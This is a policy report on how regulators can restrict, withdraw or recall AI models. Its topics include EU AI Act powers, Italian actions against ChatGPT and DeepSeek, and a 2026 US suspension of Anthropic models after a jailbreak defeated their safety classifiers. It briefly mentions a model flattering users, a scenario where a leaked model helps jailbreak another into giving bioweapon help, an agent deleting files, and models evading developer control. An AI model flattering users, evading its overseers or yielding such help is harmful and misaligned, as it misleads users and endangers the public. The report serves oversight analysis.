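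A regulator can also obtain concessions by agreement that it could not order. When the European Commission imposes a remedy for a breach of competition law, the remedy must be proportionate to the breach, and the Commission can break up a company only if no equally effective and less burdensome behavioural remedy exists. Commitments face a looser test, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case about De Beers' offer to stop buying rough diamonds from the Russian producer Alrosa. Alrosa sued because it was about to lose a major customer. A lower court thought milder terms would have been enough, but the Court of Justice held that judges may not substitute their own view of the economics for the Commission's, according to vLex's summary of the judgment. That freedom helps a regulator deal with an unfamiliar risk, but the resulting agreements can harm third parties such as Alrosa.

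Settling a case also leaves the law unclear. Mondaq describes a Spanish service station tenant who challenged a supply contract with the oil company Repsol, although Repsol had already given the Commission commitments about such contracts. The Court of Justice held that the commitments did not prevent a national court from examining whether the contract was lawful. People left out of a settlement can therefore still go to court, but they have to prove their case without a Commission finding to rely on. The uncertainty may be greater for AI, because the AI Act is new and no court has yet decided what counts as adequate mitigation of a systemic risk. If the AI Office settled its first ten cases, later providers could see what those companies had agreed to, but they would still not know what the law requires.

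Private bargaining can also produce weak terms, since the company knows more about its model than the regulator does and will propose the safeguard that costs it least. Publishing the offer for a month, as competition law requires, lets rivals, researchers and customers point out what is missing. Article 93(3) does not require publication, but its text does not forbid it. Parts of an AI safeguard would have to stay secret so that attackers could not exploit them, and the Commission could show those parts to its scientific panel instead.

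Christoph thinks that Article 93(3) could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses it early and openly. A good first case would involve a safeguard that the office can test itself and a provider that believes the office would otherwise restrict its model. If the office settled with OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins of 2026 before evaluating any model, it would have to rely largely on what the companies told it to judge whether the promised safeguards were adequate.

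## Withdrawing or recalling a model already in use

The AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but it defines those words only for AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For a system that deployers already have, recall is any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the text of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

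Withdrawal is easy to apply to a model because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" covers models as well as systems, even free ones. To withdraw a model, a provider would stop selling access to it and stop offering its weights for download.

Recall is harder to apply to models. A model often goes first to a *downstream provider*, a company that builds its own product on it, so a recall would have to disable the model inside other companies' products. The Act also defines a *deployer* as someone who uses a system under their own authority, excluding personal, non-professional use. Under a literal reading, a recall would therefore not cover a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home. The Commission would probably argue for a broader reading, since the danger does not depend on whether the use is professional.

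Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, so a provider that seriously tries to disable every copy of a model but fails could argue that it has carried out the recall.

### What a provider can switch off

| Where the model runs | Who must act | What a recall can achieve | What may remain in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own computers | The provider | A shutdown, or a return to an earlier version | Only what the model has already produced |
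| A cloud partner's computers | The provider and the partner | A shutdown once the partner cooperates | The partner's service until then |
| A customer's computers, under a private contract | The customer | Deletion, if the contract requires it | Any copy the customer keeps |
| Anywhere, after a public download | Everyone with a copy | An end to official downloads and to some hosting and sales | Private copies and uncooperative hosts |

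A provider that runs its own model can replace it with an earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter its users excessively. The company began the rollback within days and finished it in about a day. A rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the same fault. In *Deployment corrections*, an early plan for such emergencies, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) suggest removing previous versions too if nobody knows whether a rollback would solve the problem.

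Large cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models. Article 93 lets the Commission send a request to the provider, and the Act's definition of a "distributor" covers companies that supply AI systems but does not mention models. The Commission may therefore have to rely on the provider's contract with its cloud partner. If that contract does not let the provider demand an immediate shutdown, the recall could stall while the two companies negotiate.

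Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, the provider may lack the right to tell people to stop using them, because many open models come with the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence. A government could still forbid companies in its jurisdiction to host, sell or commercially use the model, but it would need powers over those companies as well as the provider. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan because they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

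Open weights can also force another company to withdraw its model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the weights of a capable model leak, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the safety filters of a stronger, hosted model. The company hosting the stronger model cannot fix the filters fast enough, and the model begins to reveal how to make an airborne form of rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for trusted customers, but shuts it down for everyone because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

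### What a recall costs

The longer a model has been in use, the more products stop working when it is withdrawn. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Neither was available long enough for many other companies to build it into their products. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will be less willing to act once customers depend on a model, and that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

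Users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw, as can technical dependence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Those users had been given a newer model, so a regulator that removed a popular model without a replacement should expect a stronger reaction.

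A recall also takes the model away from people who use it for protection. A hospital's security staff, for example, may rely on it to find weaknesses in their software before criminals do. If the weights are public, the hospital will probably comply with the recall while criminals keep using the model.

A recall also prevents less harm if users move to another model. In the simple model of credibility, suppose a dangerous AI model could do 100 units of harm and the regulator would lose 30 units by recalling it. If 70 percent of the harmful use would move to an equally capable rival, the recall would avert only 30 units of harm. Even a regulator certain of the danger would gain only as much as it lost, so it would have no reason to act.

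This objection is strongest when the danger is a capability that several models share, such as skill at writing malicious code. A regulator recalling a model for such a capability would need to act against several providers at once. The objection is much weaker when the danger is a defect specific to one model. If one company's agent deletes customers' files and its rivals' agents do not, customers who switch are safer.

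### Preparing for withdrawal

Providers can make recall less disruptive by planning for it before release. O'Brien and colleagues propose a plan that names a specific danger, the evidence that would trigger action, and the action itself. In their example, the danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is evidence that somebody has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen. If such evidence appears, the company calls an emergency meeting and restricts the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the company has fixed the problem.

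Customers also need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require such a plan wherever an interruption could cause serious harm. The contract should also state that the provider may restrict the model, so that customers cannot claim the provider promised uninterrupted service. A fallback does not make every use acceptable, and for a decision such as launching a nuclear weapon, the paper suggests it may be wiser to limit the model's role from the start.

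Someone must also have the authority to act. A filter that blocks the design of a pathogen has to work automatically, because the harm is done once the text reaches the user. Slower dangers leave time for a person to decide, and the paper suggests giving several people that authority, as in Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

In the numerical example, suppose these preparations reduce the regulator's cost from 30 to 12, because fewer customers suffer and fewer complain. A recall would then be worth ordering if the regulator were more than 40 percent sure of the danger, even though most harmful use would still move elsewhere.

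Notice periods are already common for routine model retirements. Anthropic, for example, has told business customers to expect at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Sixty days is far too long to wait in an emergency, but each routine retirement gives customers practice in switching models. A provider could also rehearse a rollback by sending 1 percent of its traffic to an older model for an hour and recording which customers' products fail.

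Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice promise that if they judge a model's systemic risk to be unacceptable, they will act before going any further. The possible steps include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The company makes that judgement itself, and it could keep the promise while leaving its customers without a replacement, so a regulator would do well to ask for a fallback plan separately. O'Brien and colleagues point out that applicants for an American nuclear operating licence must submit emergency plans, which is a precedent for requiring a fallback plan before operations begin.

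### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy was the first Western country to force a major chatbot offline. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, and ten days later the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not practically run ChatGPT there without using such data, so it blocked access from the country.

The regulator then set out what OpenAI had to do to return. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions:

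- OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people signed up, and choose a different legal justification for training on that data.
- It had to let people object to the use of their data and correct or erase false statements about themselves.
- Users had to declare that they were adults. A system that verified ages could wait until 30 September.
- By 15 May, OpenAI had to run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

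ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. DW quotes the regulator describing better transparency and rights "for European users", so one country's order improved the service for users in other European countries too. The changes mainly concerned information, consent and age. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model, which helps explain why the company could meet them so quickly.

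Punishment took much longer, and the Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024. The €15 million fine was for offences that included training without a proven legal basis and failing to report the breach. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign the regulator had ordered. The campaign was due after the service had returned, when the Garante could no longer use the ban as leverage.

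The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. OpenAI had by then come under the Irish regulator, which recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after Italy's Garante began the proceedings that led to the fine. According to the judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante should have handed the case over at that point. It passed on only the violations it considered ongoing, but the court found no legal basis for keeping the others.

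The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, which left open whether ChatGPT's launch had been lawful. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning on jurisdiction and warns of a gap in enforcement around a product's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one by a European privacy regulator about that period.

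The temporary ban therefore achieved more than the fine. It led OpenAI to change the product within a month, while the fine came 19 months after the ban and was overturned in court. National regulators can probably still impose such bans after the judgment, because the court noted that EU privacy law lets them take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. But the ban needed OpenAI's cooperation to work. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, and it could meet the conditions without giving up anything central to its business.

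### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante had much less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the regulator asked how the company used personal data. By the next day, according to Reuters, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although it still worked for people who had already downloaded it.

DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to EU privacy law. The regulator disagreed and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop using the data of people in Italy immediately. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that Italians could still reach the service through its website that day, and that registered users could still log in.

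In the Act's terms, DeepSeek had done something close to withdrawing its app, but had not recalled it. The order did not quickly change that. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that the company had only partly obeyed, because the website and the installed apps still worked.

A year later, another Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM), closed an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned people clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. In return, DeepSeek committed to improvements that covered the websites and apps through which people use such chatbots, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. DeepSeek had 120 days to report on its progress and faced a fine of up to €10 million if it failed to make the changes, as The Star's *DeepSeek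 to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) explains.

The Cross-Border Data Forum nevertheless describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded" from Italy. This description is hard to reconcile with the working website in 2025 or with commitments meant to help Italian users in 2026. The block made the service harder for new users to find but did not remove it.

Two differences from the ChatGPT case probably explain most of this. OpenAI accepted that it had to deal with the Garante, while DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it and had no representative in the EU. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but it would have struggled to enforce them against a company in China. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights. The order covered personal data used in DeepSeek's own service, so another company could run the same model for Italians without breaching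 it.

### Tesla's software recall

Car makers can now carry out a recall remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to make drivers pay attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had been investigating for more than two years. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

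Tesla sent the cars a free software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention. Owners kept both the car and Autopilot. The software update almost completely avoided the problem with a recall of this size for a physical defect, where the manufacturer has to persuade two million people to visit a garage and many never do.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, after learning of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. The crash count alone is weak evidence that the update failed, since some crashes are inevitable among two million cars. The design of the remedy was more worrying. NHTSA noted that owners had to opt in to part of it, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

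An AI provider could update its model just as quickly and report that every customer had the new version. The regulator would need a test of the repaired model to know whether the danger had gone, preferably a test it had chosen before the repair. The regulator would also have to choose the right power. Tesla's update would not count as a recall under the AI Act, because it neither disabled Autopilot nor took it out of service. The update was closer to a mitigation measure, which the Commission can request only after an evaluation.

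### Orders to delete a model

The most complete form of recall is to destroy the model. The FTC has obtained this in several settlements with companies it accused of misusing personal data. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photographs without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

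Deleting the data alone would have let these companies keep most of what they had gained from it, because a model retains what it learned from a photograph after the photograph is deleted. Deleting the model as well takes away that advantage and discourages other companies from training first and asking for permission later.

The FTC has also tried to get copies outside the company deleted. In 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Telling third parties works when the company knows who has the copies, as it would with a few suppliers, but not when anyone could have downloaded the file.

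Everalbum's photo app had already closed when the company settled, and WW could still run its business without the children's data. A frontier model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and thousands of other products may depend on it. If a small part of its training data was unlawful, a court might well consider deleting the model disproportionate, and the provider would have a strong incentive to contest the order. Retraining without the disputed data would be less drastic, but it could take months, and the regulator would have to decide whether the old model could stay in use until then.

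## How the US government suspended and staged model releases in 2026

Congress has given no federal agency explicit power to take an unsafe frontier model off the market, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to pull two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary review of new models |
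| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
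| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its review framework is complete, but does not publish it |

### Executive Order 14409

In April, Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was too good at finding flaws in software to release widely. It shared the model with a limited group of organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. By June about 200 firms had access, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

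The administration responded with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, before releasing it to "other trusted partners" whom it and the government would choose together. The order sets no time limit on this limited release.

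Developers can decline to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used such authority.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part or if 30 days is too short. The president had declined to sign an earlier draft of the order with a 90-day review because it was too regulatory. But a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the final version was still "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

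### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has strong *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to Glasswing partners. The US government and others tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

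Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The officials phoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The two sides disagree about those calls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. A source close to the company says that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

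The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned customers to check for products that switch automatically to Anthropic's newest model, because these might stop working. But Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and few businesses could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days.

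### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government's case starts with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to them. If that was true, criminals could have had the same access within hours, and it made sense to suspend the model before investigating.

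Anthropic denies that the jailbreak went that far. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified some software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

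If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented almost none of the harm described in the report, since an attacker could have used another model. The suspension was worthwhile only if the same jailbreak, or a variation on it, could have unlocked a capability that other models lacked.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on this point. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter, and Anthropic received only verbal evidence at first.

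The government's own testers may have agreed. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards would be awkward for the department, which had suspended the model over them.

None of this makes the decision on 12 June unreasonable. Officials had a report from a major cloud company, a model with unusual abilities, and no quick way to learn how far the jailbreak went. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 19 days is harder to justify if the comparison with weaker models was available early, and Anthropic had mentioned such a comparison in its statement on the first evening.

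### A power borrowed from export law

An export usually involves sending something to another country. Anthropic's foreign customers sent questions to a model and received answers, but never got a copy of the model. The Commerce Department therefore needed a legal theory under which access to a model counts as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the Commerce Department had a good legal basis for restricting access to Fable. The department used an "is informed" letter, which can tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the concept of a *deemed export*, meaning the release of technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil. But Fable users see neither the model's weights nor its code. The department had explained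 in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China. But it applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military use it feared.

The department's best reply would probably be that access can transfer some of the technology through *distillation*, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about this. But the same export rules exempt finished software from the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct its source code. The Harvard Law Review argues that there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly than such reconstruction.

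The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's outputs are "informational materials", which a related law protects from government control. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions a week later, which probably left the court much less to decide.

The department could act quickly because it did not have to publish a standard, hold a hearing or prove that the model was dangerous before it sent the letter. The lack of these requirements also makes the legal basis for the power doubtful. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, even an interim order requires a finding that the provider appears to have broken the law.

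### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. The letter removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of companies and federal agencies at more than 100.

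The letter limited who could use the model without restricting its abilities. The version with fewer safeguards was released while the safer one stayed off the market. The reason was that the government could check a hundred organisations, many of which defend important computer systems, but not the general public.

The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though outsiders would need separate tests to confirm this. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

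A classifier built to block one jailbreak technique does not stop new ones. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that is probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a range of dangerous behaviour. It classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor, and expects people to find more. If the government objected to any bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, the new classifier did not resolve that objection. The government either accepted a lower standard than its letter implied or cared as much about Anthropic's cooperation as about the fix.

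Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic staff would be on hand during the tests. The company also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and set aside computing power for government research.

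These are promises in a blog post, with no procedure for outsiders to comment and no stated penalty for breaking them. The wording also leaves open who decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify. Anthropic still has a strong reason to keep these promises, because the Commerce Department could send another letter.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something more useful to discuss on 12 June than whether Anthropic was being helpful. However, companies that write the scale may be tempted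 to make their own failures look minor.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

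OpenAI complied on 26 June, giving access to about 20 customers it did not name. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argues that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. It describes the limited release as the best route to a broad release within weeks.

The limit covered all three models in the GPT-5.6 series. Sol was OpenAI's most capable model yet for cybersecurity, although in tests on two web browsers it found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so holding it back probably did little for security. It may have been easier to treat the whole series alike.

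OpenAI mainly hoped to learn from these customers whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Evidence about misuse had to come from testers, including CAISI. OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions while CAISI examined the models.

A source told Axios that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch after those tests (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026). The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were. He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

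The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to the part of the executive order that says it does not create a licensing requirement.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order had promised a more regular process, and on 3 August the White House announced it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials met leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

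Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed models that combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, although governments have the most reason to test these before release.

Secrecy helps the companies that have already seen the rules. A smaller developer cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, or prepare for one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the framework. The government had still not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including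 which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it does not justify hiding the deadlines, the categories of model covered, or a company's right to contest a decision.

Because of this secrecy, unless a company or an official says so, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government reviewed a particular model released after GPT-5.6 or asked for changes to it. The public steps that autumn concerned companies' general conduct more than particular releases. By 30 September, Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

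In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved. It warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By early December it had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

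Government approval seems to have remained the working assumption. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### Whether this is licensing

No US rule requires companies to get permission before selling an AI model, and they can legally ignore a request from the White House. The White House's denial therefore accurately describes the executive order.

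Critics reply that practice matters more than the text. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls act as an implicit threat behind every later request. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects when the public can use a model, which is most of what a licensing agency does. The critic on LessWrong reached a similar conclusion, but was worried about too much regulation, while the Center is worried about too little law.

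Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who could use the newest model. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access and denying it to the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but secret rules would make it difficult to detect.

Some critics would let the government keep the power. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The main disagreement is therefore about who sets the standard and who can check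 the decision.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the GPT-5.6 release, since OpenAI waited for the government before selling the model to the public. Whether it fits the following months is less certain, because so little is known about individual reviews. The practice is also worse for companies than licensing in one respect, because a licence holder normally gets a document it can show to customers and defend in court, while OpenAI received only a go-ahead that the White House denied giving.

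### What made the threat believable

The suspension is good evidence that a government will act against a leading AI company. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round and was preparing to go public. The administration had promised not to burden AI companies with regulation, yet it stopped sales of Anthropic's newest models within hours of raising the problem.

The restrictions were easier for the government to impose because the models were only three days old, customers could fall back on older ones, and officials could lift the restrictions at any time. Officials told Anthropic they would do so once it had dealt with their concerns. A permanent ban would have been much harder to reconcile with the president's promises, and nobody appears to have threatened one. This fits the argument that a temporary measure is a more credible threat than a veto, but it does not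 show what the government would have done if Anthropic had been unable to fix the problem.

The government may also have found it easier to act because it was already in conflict with Anthropic and had less goodwill to lose. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of its models. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how the government would treat a company it liked.

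OpenAI's behaviour suggests that other companies took the threat seriously. It accepted a limit it disliked only two weeks after the suspension, and it must have known what could happen if it refused. But the government asked for a delay of only 13 days, which harms a company much less than a sudden shutdown, so even a small chance of an order would have made compliance worthwhile. A request to hold back a model for six months would be a much better test of how seriously companies take the threat.

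The lack of a standard may have made companies more cautious, because they could not tell how close they were to government action. That helps a regulator in the short run, but it also makes defiance weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. If Anthropic's account is right, it had 90 minutes to withdraw a product and was not told what was wrong with it. An honest company with a safe model might well have hesitated in that position.

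A similar ban may also work less well next time. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users, and Greenberg Traurig has already advised businesses to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. A provider able to check nationality could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans, including any criminals among them. It would also lose less money while it challenged the order in court.

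## What proposed US laws would let the government order

Since the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills that deal directly with unsafe AI models. None had become law by early December, and any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Two House bills set out in full the powers they would give the government. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The last three rows of the table rely on press reports.

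| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Lesser measures | How long an order lasts | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary | Limits on users, uses or access; use only with named safeguards | Up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | Hearing at the department, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already happened | The homeland security secretary | Any proportionate step, such as suspending one account | No stated limit | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
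| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophe from listed causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Unclear | Unclear | In court, before any block |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | A model that the government judges unsafe | Under negotiation | Demands for proof; government audits | Unclear | Federal court |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | A breach of a safety board's standards | A board in the Commerce Department | Standards and daily fines | Unclear | Unclear |

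### Partial orders under the FRONTIER Act

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of three ways:

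- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

An order can apply to certain people, uses or means of access, and can depend on whether a particular safeguard is in place. The secretary could let hospitals keep using a model while blocking public access, or stop the model from answering questions about viruses until a filter works. The power also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's powers of restriction, withdrawal and recall do not.

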